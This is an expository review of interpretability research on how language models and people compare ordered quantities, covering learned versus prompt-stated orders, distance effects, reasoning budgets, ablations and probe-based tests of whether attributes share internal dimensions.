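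In a harder version, the training data omitted some entities' values for each attribute and compared those entities only with entities whose values were stated. The network correctly answered 99.3% of the test comparisons between two entities with unstated values, while guessing would get a third right. It also inferred most of the missing values. A model can thus learn unstated magnitudes from comparisons, at least when it knows the magnitudes of the other items.

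The tracing shows that the network retrieves two values and compares them, as the magnitude account describes. It does not show that the values lie in order along a direction, which is an important part of that account. Because each of the 20 values was a separate token, the later layers could have learned a table of all 400 pairs of values instead.

The task was also simpler than a question like "Is the Danube longer than the Rhine?", where the attribute comes after the first river. In the task, the attribute came before both entities, so the network could retrieve only the relevant value at each one.

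No one seems to have traced the comparison this way for heights, dates or other attributes that a pretrained language model has to recall. The start years in the GPT-2 task are dates, but they appear in the prompt. El-Shangiti and colleagues did not trace which heads and neurons compared the two birth years. Doing so would mean finding the first token whose activations contain both recalled years, then patching each year separately. Patching a direction that holds Popper's birth year should change the answer when the source prompt replaces Popper, and have no effect when it replaces only Arendt.

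## Orders learned in training and orders stated in the prompt

A prompt can also supply an order without any magnitudes. If the only information given is that Leo is taller than Max, Max is taller than Owen, and Owen is taller than Zoe, the model has no heights to recall. To place Leo above Zoe, it has to chain the three facts together or work out a rank for each name as it reads. It may need to do neither when comparing the sizes of windmills and toasters, because it may already store them.

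Russin and colleagues distinguish a geometric strategy, which compares stored ranks, from an algebraic strategy, which chains stated facts. They predict that a learner capable of both will compare ranks for orders learned in training and chain facts for orders stated only in the prompt. As the symbolic distance between two items grows, the learner's accuracy should therefore rise for learned orders and fall for stated ones.

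### How chaining makes distant pairs harder

In Russin and colleagues' full algorithm for chaining, the learner starts at one of the two items and steps along the order in a random direction. If it reaches the other item, it has the answer. If it reaches the end of the order first, the other item must lie in the opposite direction, which also gives the answer. If the two items are neighbours, the learner needs no steps, because the prompt states their relation.

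For two items d ranks apart in an order of n items, walking towards the other item takes d steps, and walking away from it takes (n − 1 − d)/2 steps on average. The expected number of steps is the average of the two, (n − 1 + d)/4. With nine items, that is 2.5 steps for a pair two ranks apart and 3.5 steps for a pair six ranks apart.

The table shows the resulting accuracy for nine items, excluding questions about the two end items. As in the simpler version described earlier, the random limit is one to five steps. The row for stored ranks again uses noise of σ = 3.

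| Symbolic distance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored ranks | 63% | 75% | 84% | 91% | 95% | 98% |
| Chaining | 100% | 85% | 82.5% | 80% | 77.5% | 75% |

Most of the drop for chaining comes between distances 1 and 2, where the learner can no longer read the answer directly from the prompt. After that, the drop is only 2.5 percentage points for each extra rank.

### Small transformers and people

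Russin and colleagues trained ten small transformers on orders stated in the prompt, showing them worked chains of steps. They then fine-tuned each network on one fixed order of seven items, using only neighbouring pairs and immediate answers. To test the learned order, they asked about these seven items in prompts that gave relations among unrelated items. To test stated orders, they asked about new items in prompts that gave every neighbouring relation.

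Accuracy rose with distance for the learned order and fell with distance for stated orders. The number of written steps a network needed to reach 90% of its best accuracy grew with distance only for stated orders.

The networks were trained on worked chains, so it isn't surprising that they chained. Networks trained on three of the four forms of chain needed more steps for distant pairs. In the fourth form, the network wrote down each relation it had inferred so far, such as "Leo is taller than Owen". Networks trained on this form needed slightly fewer steps for distant pairs, which Russin and colleagues suggest may be due to a shortcut.

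Forty people took a similar test, in which they learned which of two everyday objects some aliens preferred. According to the fitted statistical model, a typical participant's accuracy on the learned order rose from about 74% for neighbours to 92% for pairs six ranks apart, while accuracy on stated orders fell from about 94% to 70%. Average response times for stated orders rose from about 5 seconds for neighbours to 15 seconds for the most distant pair, but stayed between 1.7 and 3.3 seconds for the learned order.

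Only 22 of the 40 participants showed both accuracy effects. Response times were more consistent, with 39 of the 40 taking longer on distant pairs in stated orders.

### Direct answers from large models

Russin and colleagues also tested 22 open language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The learned orders ranked countries, US states and cities by population, animals by body mass, and countries by surface area. The stated orders ranked 11 common first names by height or 11 invented cities by population. The prompt listed the ten relations between neighbouring items in scrambled order, and the questions were only about the middle seven items.

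The models had to judge statements such as "Bob is taller than Mary" as true or false, without writing any reasoning. Each pair appeared once in a true statement and once in a false one, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%.

Russin and colleagues excluded from this comparison four models that did no better than chance on the learned orders. In 15 of the remaining 18, accuracy rose with distance for learned orders and fell with distance for stated ones.

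The size of the effect for learned orders partly reflects the choice of items. Russin and colleagues ran a pilot with Qwen3-32B and spaced the items so that accuracy would be near chance for neighbours and near perfect for the most distant pairs. For every attribute except city population, each item was larger than the one below it by about the same ratio (1.62 for countries). Differences in rank were therefore nearly proportional to differences in log magnitude, and the results can't show which made a comparison easier.

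The reverse distance effect for stated orders may have a simpler explanation than chaining. A model could look up neighbouring pairs in the prompt and guess on all the others, as one of Geerts and colleagues' small transformers did on pairs from the middle of the order. Its accuracy would be 100% at distance 1 and 50% at distances 2 to 6. A straight line fitted to those six values falls by about 7 percentage points per rank, so this model would count as having a reverse distance effect even though it never chained facts. The effect in direct answers therefore suggests that the models had no ranks ready to compare, but it doesn't show that they chained facts internally.

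### Reasoning budgets

Written reasoning gives better evidence of chaining. Russin and colleagues let the models reason for up to 1,024 tokens and also cut the reasoning off at nine shorter lengths, forcing an answer each time. They defined the required budget as the shortest length that gave 90% of a model's best accuracy.

In 18 of the 19 models for which this budget could be estimated, it was larger for stated orders than for learned ones, and for stated orders it grew with the distance between the items. A model that needs longer to answer about distant pairs is probably doing more computation on them, which lookup and guessing would not explain.

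Russin and colleagues also counted the inferences in the written reasoning of two models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Each inference joins two relations that share an item, so comparing two items d ranks apart requires d − 1 inferences. By 512 tokens, both models had written at least 90% of the required inferences at every distance.

The reasoning did not always follow the simple walk in the algorithm. In two examples that Russin and colleagues print, Qwen3-32B listed all ten relations, joined them into longer chains until the two items were connected, then rechecked each link. The model was partly working out the whole order, though in text rather than in its internal states.

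### Earlier reports of the ordinary effect

Rane and colleagues (2025) and Wu and Deng (2025) had reported that language models do better on distant pairs even when the prompt supplies the order. Russin and colleagues mention these results but don't directly explain why their own results differ, though two of their other remarks suggest possible reasons.

Some models did better on pairs close to either end of the order, so Russin and colleagues used 11 items and asked about only seven. In a seven-item order where every pair is tested, a third of the neighbouring pairs include an end item, as do all pairs five or six ranks apart. Suppose a model has learned only which items are at the top and bottom, and answers at chance on every pair that includes neither. It would score 67% on neighbours and 100% on the most distant pairs. These scores would show an ordinary distance effect even though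 the model had learned nothing about the order in between.

A model could also work out ranks while reading the prompt and then compare them, which would make distant pairs easier too. Russin and colleagues argue that chaining takes less work, because it uses only some of the stated facts, while ranking the items requires all of them. This argument is less convincing for a language model, which has to process the whole prompt before it answers anyway. They acknowledge that this makes their result surprising. They speculate that a model's fixed number of layers limits how many facts it can combine before it starts writing, or that ranking items in one pass is hard to learn.

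At least some transformers can rank items in one pass, since the small network that Geerts and colleagues trained on regression problems seemed to do so. Different models may therefore use different methods. Testing the same models with and without the end items would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of pairs.

### When the prompt contradicts what a model has learned

A prompt can also state a false order for familiar items. Russin and colleagues gave the models relations that matched the real order, reversed it or shuffled it, and told them to rely only on the comparisons in the prompt. In the reversed version for US states, New Mexico had the largest population and California the smallest.

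In 81 of the 110 combinations of 22 models and five attributes, direct answers were more accurate when the prompt matched the real order than when it reversed it. Models that were more accurate on an order without help from the prompt also tended to do worse when the prompt reversed it, as expected if the learned order interfered.

However, accuracy on reversed prompts rarely fell far below 50%. If the models had ignored the prompt and compared stored magnitudes, they would have been wrong on most of these questions. The learned order seems to have made the stated order harder to use without fully replacing it.

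By contrast, when one order had made up 20% of the small transformers' training examples, they mostly followed that order even on prompts that reversed it. Their direct answers to those prompts were below chance for all pairs except neighbours, but they recovered when they wrote out steps.

Written reasoning also helped the large models. Accuracy on reversed prompts rose with the reasoning budget in 98 of the 110 combinations. In 89 combinations, it was at least 10 percentage points higher with the full 1,024 tokens than with direct answers. When the prompt reversed the order, distant pairs required more reasoning than neighbours in 57 of the 66 combinations with an estimate for both, compared with only 52 of 89 when the prompt matched the real order.

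Learned facts can still enter the written reasoning. In one example, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was asked whether New York had a larger population than Alabama, which was false under the reversed order. It built one chain from New York down to Texas and another from Kansas down to Alabama. It joined them by placing Texas above Kansas, which is true of the real states but contradicts the prompt. The model wrote that this creates a loop but still concluded that New York is larger.

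People showed a similar conflict. Russin and colleagues gave 99 participants statements that ranked nine animals by weight, either in the real order or in a shuffled one. With the real order, accuracy rose with distance and the median participant answered in 1.9 seconds. With shuffled orders, accuracy fell with distance and the median response time was 10.3 seconds.

The shuffled orders still agreed with reality on half the questions. On those questions, participants got 95% of neighbouring pairs right and 83–87% of the others. On questions where the statements contradicted reality, they got 76% of neighbouring pairs right and 56–61% of the others. More people in the shuffled group quit or answered at chance, but the differences between the groups remained when Russin and colleagues included everyone who finished except those who had obviously answered carelessly.

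### How training data affects the balance

Some orders in ordinary text hardly change, such as the relative sizes of windmills and toasters, while others apply only in one story, such as the relative heights of people called Leo and Max. Russin and colleagues tested how this mixture affects learning by training small transformers on 100 orders of the same items, with a separate cue for each order. The m-th most common order appeared with probability proportional to 1/m^α, so all orders were equally common at α = 0 and a few dominated at high α.

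Networks trained on more varied orders did better on new orders stated in the prompt and worse on orders learned in training. With α between 2 and 4, they did well on both. In this range, the most common order makes up between 61% and 92% of the examples, so a network can learn to chain facts even if most of its training examples use a single order. Some variety seems necessary, though, because in the experiments on conflicting prompts, networks that saw the same order in every example never learned to override it by reasoning.

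When Russin and colleagues fine-tuned networks on up to ten orders, accuracy on a learned order fell more steeply if the orders ranked the same items differently than if each order had its own items. This would be expected on a magnitude account, because conflicting orders require several values for the same item, and the network has to use the cue to choose between them.

### Erasing magnitudes and removing attention heads

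Russin and colleagues tested whether learned and stated orders depend on different parts of a model by changing Qwen3-32B in two ways. In one, they erased the magnitude direction for the populations of countries, cities or US states at every layer. In the other, they removed 32 of the model's 4,096 attention heads by replacing each head's output with its average. These context-reading heads attended most to the relevant facts in the prompt while the model wrote out its inferences.

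Erasing the magnitude direction reduced accuracy on learned orders and, for US states, largely removed the distance effect. It did not reduce accuracy on stated orders when answers followed written reasoning. Removing the context-reading heads made reasoning over stated orders less accurate but hardly changed answers about learned orders. Erasing a random direction or removing 32 random heads had little effect on answers about either kind of order.

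This pattern, called a double dissociation, is stronger evidence than either result alone. If one intervention had simply damaged the model more overall, it should have hurt both abilities more than the other did. Each result is based on 90 questions, which gives a standard error of about 5 percentage points, but the pattern was the same for all three attributes.

However, Russin and colleagues tested learned orders with direct answers and stated orders after 1,024 tokens of reasoning, so the dissociation could partly reflect the difference between direct answers and written reasoning. Testing direct answers about stated orders after removing the heads would help, although those answers may already be too inaccurate to drop much further.

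Removing two context-reading heads had a similar effect in the small transformers trained for the conflict experiments. But in those trained for the distance experiments, removing two random heads damaged reasoning about stated orders about as much as removing the context-reading heads did. Reasoning in these networks apparently depended on many heads, not just a specialised pair.

Russin and colleagues also inverted the magnitude direction by reflecting each item's position around the average. If a model compares items only by these positions, the order should reverse, and a model that was right 80% of the time should be right only 20% of the time. The small transformers' accuracy fell below chance, and their distance effect reversed. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell, but not below chance.

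Similarly, writing an unrelated order along the direction shifted the small transformers' direct answers towards the new order, but shifted those of Qwen3-32B only slightly. Erasure shows that Qwen3-32B needs something along this direction to compare learned items. But inverting the direction did not reverse the model's answers, which suggests that the direction is not a complete scale that the model reads directly. The model may combine magnitude with other information about each item, which would explain why an artificial value does not work like a normal one.

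### Directions for above, below, left and right

Chaining also requires a model to represent each stated relation. "Max is shorter than Leo" and "Leo is taller than Max" mean the same thing, so a model could represent "taller" and "shorter" as opposite values along one direction. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* tests this idea with probes for six spatial relations between objects in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

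The paper compares the probes' directions at three layers, using the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means perpendicular. The text describes inverse relations as opposite, but the reported cosines are positive, probably because the researchers reversed one direction in each pair before comparing them. On that reading, the figures show how close each pair is to being exactly opposite, where 1 is a perfect match:

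| Pair | Full internal state | After reduction to a few dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Left and right | 0.82 to 0.97 | Above 0.99 |
| Above and below | 0.39 to 0.54 | 0.73 to 0.98 |
| In front and behind | 0.07 to 0.12 | 0.88 to 0.995 |

In the full state, the directions for left and right are close to opposite, those for above and below are only partly opposite, and those for in front and behind are hardly opposite at all. Each probe separates one relation from the other five, so even unrelated relations would show some opposition. If all six relations had equally distinct, unrelated codes, their directions would have cosines of about −0.2 with each other, which the table would show as 0.2. In front and behind are less opposed than that.

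The reduced figures look much better, but principal component analysis can exaggerate opposition because it keeps the dimensions along which the directions differ most. For example, two perpendicular vectors of equal length differ most along the line between their tips, where their components have opposite signs. Keeping only that line would make them look exactly opposite. The full-state figures are therefore the better guide to how the model separates each pair.

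The researchers also pushed the state at the last token along these directions and asked the model where the object was. The model gave the intended answer every time for "above", "below" and "left", 79% of the time for "right", 62% for "in front" and 5% for "behind". The paper suggests that "in front of" is harder because it covers several tokens, but that doesn't explain why "behind", a single word, did worst.

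These pushes show that the directions can control which word the model gives, but a push that only made the word "above" more likely would also succeed. A better test would push towards "the watch is above the radio" and then ask where the radio is. If the model represents the relation between the two objects, it should answer "below".

None of this tests transitive inference, because the probes used sentences with only one relation. To extend the experiment to ordering, researchers could write a prompt saying that a watch is above a radio and the radio is above a lamp, then check whether the model's internal state represents the watch as above the lamp before the model answers.

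### Codes for the order of mention

A model also represents the order in which facts appear in its prompt. Zhou (2026) studied this in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* with lists such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." Switching the question from what Alice eats to what Bob eats changes the model's internal state at the end of the prompt. Zhou averaged this change over many lists and called the result the ordinal vector.

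The explanation that Zhou proposes is that the state at the end of the question has the form

h = c + a_p + ε

where c depends on the list, ε is a small error, and a_p is an address for the p-th fact that is the same in every list. Switching from the first fact to the second should therefore always add a₂ − a₁, whatever the names are. Swapping the two facts in the list should reverse the change.

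In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Gemma-3-4B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the ordinal vector had cosines of 0.88 to 0.93 with the changes for new pairs of names. When the facts were in the opposite order, the vector nearly reversed, with cosines of −0.82 to −0.93.

Adding the vector could also change a model's answer. In a new list beginning with Petra eating buckwheat and Freya eating amaranth, adding it to a question about Petra should make the model answer "amaranth" instead of "buckwheat". On lists of four facts, these edits succeeded 84.1% of the time for Qwen, 53.9% for Gemma and 36.2% for Llama, while random directions almost never worked.

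These addresses correspond to the order of the facts rather than the order of the names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. For lists like this, in at least 96% of cases for each of the three models, the state was closer to the address of the right fact than to the address matching the name's position.

Zhou cites earlier studies that found order encoded in a model's states at the names or objects. Editing a low-dimensional part of those states changed which object the model associated with which name. Information about order of mention is therefore available both where a prompt introduces an item and where the model answers a question about it.

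This makes it harder to identify a magnitude direction in stated orders. If a prompt gives the facts about Leo, Max, Owen and Zoe from tallest to shortest, their order of mention matches their order of height. A probe trained to predict height rank could succeed by reading the order of mention, and shifting activations along the probe's direction could change an answer by making the model use a different fact.

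It could also produce a misleading distance effect. Zhou found that the first fact was the easiest to reach and that the addresses of later facts lay closer together. If a model given such a list ranked people by noisy codes for when they were mentioned, it would confuse people mentioned close together more often than people mentioned far apart. Distant pairs would then be easier even though the model had not represented anyone's height.

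Russin and colleagues scrambled the facts, which removes the match between list position and rank on average. But in any one random list of ten facts, the two still have a typical chance correlation of about a third in either direction, so a study needs many different lists. A more direct control would state the same heights in two prompts, one from tallest to shortest and the other from shortest to tallest. The difference between Leo's and Zoe's positions along a height direction should stay the same in both prompts, while the difference along a direction for order of mention should change sign.

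## Whether different orderings share one dimension

A model that compares rivers by length, cities by population and people by birth year might use one internal scale of "less" and "more" for all three, or a separate scale for each. Researchers can mean four different things when they call a dimension shared, and each meaning needs its own test.

| What the model shares | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
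| One direction for all items on one attribute | The Danube and the Vilyuy both have a position along a length direction | Fit a probe to some rivers and test it on others |
| One direction across notations and phrasings | "300" and "three hundred" have the same position | Fit a probe to one notation and test it on another |
| One direction across attributes | Long rivers and populous cities lie at the same end | Compare the angles of the directions, transfer a probe, or edit one attribute and ask about another |
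| One comparison stage | Lengths and birth years have separate scales, but the same neurons compare them | Patch an answer direction from questions about length into questions about age |

Models seem to represent items ordered by the same attribute along common directions. The evidence is mixed on whether different notations share these directions. The directions for different attributes show signs of overlap, but fame or real correlations between the attributes could explain most of these signs. No study seems to have tested directly whether lengths and dates pass through the same comparison stage.

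### How to measure sharing

The simplest test is to fit a direction for each attribute and calculate the cosine of the angle between the directions. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.2 would be very unlikely by chance. The overlap would still be small, because only 0.2² = 4% of one direction's squared length would lie along the other.

A low cosine can also hide a strong overlap, because internal states vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose the states have a variance of 100 along a direction g and a variance of 1 along every other direction. Take two probe directions:

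a = 0.3g + 0.954e₁ and b = 0.3g + 0.954e₂

Here g, e₁ and e₂ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors. The cosine between a and b is only 0.09, but most of the variation in both readings comes from g, so the readings correlate across items at 9/9.91 = 0.91. If g encodes fame, the two probes will rank mostly the same items high, even though their directions are almost perpendicular.

Probe transfer measures this agreement. A researcher fits a probe to one attribute and checks how well its predictions rank items on another. The next table uses invented numbers, each a correlation between a probe's predictions and the true values.

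| Probe fitted to | River length | City population | City area |
|---|---|---|---|
| River length | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| City population | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| City area | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Each probe predicts its own attribute well. The population probe also ranks cities by area, but cities with larger areas usually have more people. If population and area correlate at 0.57 across cities, a probe that tracks only population, and correlates with it at 0.85, should correlate with area at about 0.85 × 0.57 = 0.48. A result of 0.50 is therefore no evidence of a shared direction.

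The river probe's 0.25 on city population needs a different explanation, since rivers have no population. Fame could provide one. Suppose the probe's predictions for cities correlate at 0.45 with page views, and page views correlate at 0.5 with population. The partial correlation measures what remains after adjusting for page views:

r(ŷ, y | z) = (r(ŷ, y) − r(ŷ, z)·r(y, z)) / √((1 − r(ŷ, z)²)(1 − r(y, z)²))

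With ŷ as the prediction, y as population and z as page views, this gives (0.25 − 0.225)/0.77 = 0.03, so fame would account for nearly all of the transfer.

Editing the model's activations also tests whether the model uses the information a probe finds. If shifting a city's representation along the river-length direction makes the model state a larger population, that direction affects both attributes.

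### Brackets, tables and numbers

One direction often only approximates how a model represents even a single attribute. Heinzerling and Inui needed several components to predict an attribute well, though El-Shangiti and colleagues could change a model's comparisons of birth years by shifting its activations along one.

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, compared how models represent four ordered variables: the nesting depth of brackets, the indentation of Python code, the position of cells in a table, and the size of numbers in web text, measured by powers of ten. They tested Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and Qwen3-4B. For each value of a variable, they averaged each model's internal states, then measured how much of the variation among these averages lay along one axis.

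| Variable | Share along the main axis | Axes needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | Above 90% | 1 |
| Table column | Above 90% | 1 |
| Table row | Varies by model | 1 to 4 |
| Indentation | 47–54% | 2 to 3 |
| Size of number | 40–62% | 4 to 5 |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile with the paper's figures for Qwen3-4B, which also show the main axis reaching 98% for indentation and 95% for numbers in some layers. Bassi and Tomar suggest that a variable is arranged along one dimension when the token itself reveals its value, and needs more dimensions when the model has to combine information from elsewhere or work out a meaning. They call this classification tentative.

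One axis can account for most of the variation among average states without putting them in order. In Gemma-2-2B, the average state for bracket depth 0 pointed in a direction of its own, while the averages for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical. A single distant point can produce such a result. If ten averages lie at distance 1 from their centre, in arbitrary directions, and an eleventh lies 12 away, the main axis accounts for about 93% of the variation but only separates the eleventh from the rest. The bracket probes also generalised poorly, with at least 99% accuracy on their training tokens but only 53–57% on new ones, where guessing would give about 9%.

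Bassi and Tomar ablated the top three axes by replacing the components of a token's state along them with those from a token that had a different value. In Gemma-2-2B, this cut a probe's accuracy on table columns from 92% to 18%. Replacing three random directions made almost no difference, but that is a weak control, because three random directions out of 2,304 contain only about 0.1% of the variation on average. The ablations show where the readable information is concentrated but, as Bassi and Tomar acknowledge, not whether the model uses it, because the two measured the probe's accuracy and not the model's behaviour.

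They also looked for parts of the models that several variables share. In Gemma-2-2B, four internal features were among the 20 most responsive for more than one variable, but all four mainly detected a value of 0, as at the start of a structure. They then ranked attention heads by how strongly each rearranged the averages. Any two variables had between 0 and 8 of their top 20 heads in common. Two random sets of 20 would share about two of Gemma-2-2B's 208 heads, and fewer in the other models, so some pairs of variables probably share heads. No head was in the top 20 for all four tasks.

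### Notations, tasks and images

*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* found that probes fitted to ordinary decimals did poorly on scientific notation, and vice versa, but a probe fitted to both worked on both. The joint probe's success isn't evidence of a shared direction. If decimals lie along v₁ and scientific notation along a perpendicular direction v₂, a probe with the weights v₁ + v₂ reads both correctly, because neither has a component along the other's direction. The paper also warns that such a close fit depends on very specific prompt formats.

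Models also seem to represent the same numbers differently depending on the task. In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) put the numbers 1 to 9, as digits or words, into sentences about quantity, comparison, arithmetic, parity and sequence. In Qwen2.5-Math, the main axes for one task usually accounted for less than 20% of the variation in another. The highest figure, 36–42%, was between sentences about the next number and sentences about the previous one.

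The numbers nevertheless kept nearly the same arrangement. After rotating and rescaling one set of states to fit another, Hu and colleagues found an average mismatch of 0.010, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 when they shuffled the number labels. This doesn't show that the scales share a dimension, because any two straight, evenly spaced scales with the same number of items match perfectly after a rotation and rescaling, whatever they measure. A probe for one task could still give wrong results on the other, and the model would need an extra step to convert between them.

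Researchers can use models that accept images to test whether words and images share a scale. *Zero-Shot Rankability* derived directions from text prompts alone and used them to rank images by perceived age, crowding, photo quality and recency. These directions achieved 90% of the performance of directions fitted to labelled data, compared with 61% in an older type of image–text model. Each attribute's scale seems to carry over from words to images. Showing that age and crowding share a scale would require the direction for age to rank images by crowding as well.

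### Transfer between attributes

Singh compared the probe directions for digits, months and size adjectives in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The cosines between them were below 0.2 at every layer, and Singh concludes that each domain has its own axis. Months form a cycle, so they were unlikely to share a straight scale with digits or adjectives. The low cosine between digits and adjectives is more informative, but Singh fitted each probe to very few items (only ten for digits), and a probe fitted to so few picks up many features specific to those items.

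A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose two domains really do share one direction, which accounts for a fraction f of the variance among the items' states. Suppose also that each probe uses the direction along which states and ranks vary together most, as the first component in partial least squares does. With n items per domain, the expected cosine between the two probes is about

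1 / (1 + (1 − f)/(nf))

For ten items, this is 0.53 if the shared direction accounts for 10% of the variance and 0.17 if it accounts for 2%. For 1,000 items, it is 0.95 even at 2%. Singh's cosines are therefore evidence against a shared direction that accounts for much of the variance, but not against one that accounts for little. In some middle layers, the digit probe also predicted left-out digits less accurately than guessing the average would, so its direction in those layers means little.

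Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, tested transfer with larger samples. They expected attributes to share a subspace, and fitted a partial least squares probe for each of eight attributes, using 1,000 items per attribute. They tested every probe on all eight attributes, using 402 people and 777 places. The table gives the average absolute correlation between predicted and true values.

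| Model | Same attribute | Different attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.81 | 0.29 |

Three of the attributes are the years of a person's birth, death and start of working life. They transferred well to each other, which is unsurprising because birth year correlates at 0.96 with death year and at 0.98 with the start of working life. Transfers between these three make up six of the 56 possible transfers. If those six averaged 0.8 in Llama 3.1 8B, the other 50 would average about 0.19. Ignoring the sign also means a probe that ranked items in reverse counted as much as one that ranked them correctly, whereas a general direction for "more" should give positive correlations.

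Popularity alone could produce averages of this size, since it correlates with river length at an estimated 0.34. Takagi and colleagues adjusted for one other attribute at a time, but not for popularity.

Their adjustments show how hard it is to separate two highly correlated attributes. The probe for the start of working life predicted birth year better than the birth-year probe did. After adjustment for the other year, its predictions in Llama 3.1 8B correlated at more than 0.4 with birth year, but at less than 0.2 with the start of working life. Takagi and colleagues conclude that the model encodes birth year more strongly and mixes the less familiar attribute with it. But adjustment can also turn a small difference between correlations into a large one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe's predictions correlate at 0.82 with birth year and 0.80 with the start of working life.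 Since the two years correlate at 0.98, the partial correlations are 0.30 for birth year and −0.03 for the start of working life, so the probe would appear to predict only birth year.

Population and area are easier to separate because they correlate at only 0.57. In the same model, the population probe mostly tracked population, with an adjusted correlation above 0.7 for population and below 0.3 for area. The area probe was less specific, with correlations below 0.6 for area and above 0.4 for population. If the model represented both attributes on one scale, the two probes should have been about equally unspecific. Takagi and colleagues acknowledge that they found no single subspace for arbitrary numerical attributes.

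Language models may represent numbers in the prompt and magnitudes they recall in overlapping ways. When eight solved examples preceded a question, the average of their answers shifted the model's own answer, even after adjusting for the correct answer. This average also shifted the model's internal state along the direction for the attribute. But the examples were about the same attribute as the question, so the model may have used them as a hint about the likely range of answers.

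When Heinzerling and Inui edited activations in Llama 2 7B to change one attribute, other attributes changed almost as consistently as the target. This is the clearest sign that attributes overlap, but the rank correlations used to measure consistency don't show how large the side effects are. For example, if the model's estimate of a population changes only once, halfway through the range of edit strengths, the rank correlation is 0.87 whether the new estimate is 1% larger or a thousand times larger.

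Heinzerling and Inui also ask whether a push along a general direction that moves birth years by 100 years would move elevations by 100 metres, or by an amount that is comparably large for an elevation, perhaps 1,000 metres. A change of 100 metres would suggest that the direction encodes a scale of numbers, while a change of 1,000 metres would suggest a scale from "small" to "large" within each attribute.

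Chemical elements can help test whether a probe tracks size or popularity, because the more popular elements usually have lower atomic numbers. A probe fitted to country populations should rank elements correctly by atomic number if it tracks general size, but mostly in reverse if it tracks only popularity.

### Axes between opposite adjectives

Pairs of words such as "small" and "large" can also define a direction. The idea comes from older word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. In a method called semantic projection, Grand and colleagues drew a line from words like "small" to words like "large" and ordered things such as animals by where their vectors projected onto it. Each attribute had its own line, which leaves open how closely the lines for different attributes align.

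In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) measured the overlap among 32 scales, such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly, in Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B. They built an axis for each scale by averaging the differences between the model's internal states for ten pairs of opposites. The positions of 360 words along these axes correlated with human ratings, with correlations ranging from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8 depending on the scale.

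The axes were far from independent. Three dimensions accounted for more than 45% of the variation among them in the smaller model and more than 33% in the larger one. If the axes were perpendicular, three dimensions would account for about 9%. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) had reported a similar three-dimensional structure in models' token embeddings.

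Kozlowski and Boutyline also pushed the states at a word such as "piano" towards "beautiful" and checked whether the model became more likely to call it soft. Such side effects tended to be larger when the cosine between the two axes was larger, so cosines can predict the side effects of edits, at least for axes built this way.

But the main shared dimension ran from good to bad, not from small to large. People's ratings have the same main dimension, and since the 1950s psychologists have also found two others, weak to strong and passive to active. The weak–strong dimension is perhaps the closest to a general sense of "more", but the models' second and third dimensions did not individually match the human ones well. The experiment measured associations with single words, so it can't show whether a model uses any of these dimensions to compare two items.

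### Hierarchies of containment

Orderings can also have similar structures in different parts of the model's state. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied containment, such as Japan being part of Eastern Asia, which is part of Asia. Containment is transitive, but it doesn't order every pair of places. For example, neither Japan nor France contains the other.

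They tested four Llama and Qwen models on five domains: places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. For each level of a hierarchy, they fitted a linear map from an item's state to its parent's, then used the map to find a direction for each parent, such as "part of Germany". To test these directions, they took a prompt such as "Paris is part of", subtracted the direction for France from the state at "Paris" and added the one for Germany. The edit succeeded if the model then gave Germany a higher probability than France.

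In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions identified the right parent for 52% to 93% of items, depending on the domain, and edits succeeded 35% to 67% of the time. When Sakata and colleagues used a map from one domain in another, they could often still identify the parent, but edits succeeded much less often, and almost never for some pairs of domains. Maps from the same domain also relied on more similar parts of the state than maps from different domains did. A probe can thus transfer where an edit does not, so probe transfer between heights and dates would not by itself show that a model uses a common direction for both.

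To compare the shapes of the hierarchies, Sakata and colleagues used persistent homology, which tracks how clusters and loops form in a set of points as points farther apart are linked. Two hierarchies typically differed by 0.3 to 2.5, while a hierarchy and a set of nouns from ordinary text differed by about 4.3. Part of this gap may come from how they prepared the data. They passed the hierarchies' states through the fitted maps, averaged them and scaled them to length 1, but took the nouns' states straight from the model. A fairer baseline would use maps fitted to hierarchies with shuffled parents.

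### A shared comparison stage

Attributes could have separate scales and still share the neurons that compare their values. In Hindupur and colleagues' account of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, neurons compare two numbers on a plane that has a separate direction for each number. If attention heads copied heights or birth years into the same plane, the same neurons could compare those too.

Models may not share a comparison stage even among quantities of one kind, such as lengths. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) argues that models use separate heuristics for numbers and units. If so, a model might compare 3 kilometres with 2,000 metres without first putting them on a common scale.

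Spatial relations in Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct, a model that accepts images, provide slight evidence of a shared dimension. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied a probe for left and right to above and below, treating left as above. The probe was right only 60% of the time, but amplifying the probe's direction in the model corrected a third of the model's mistakes about vertical position. The paper suggests that both relations share a component for "first" and "second". But with only two possible answers, any intervention that changes a wrong answer corrects it. Horizontal and vertical position are also more closely related than length and age are.

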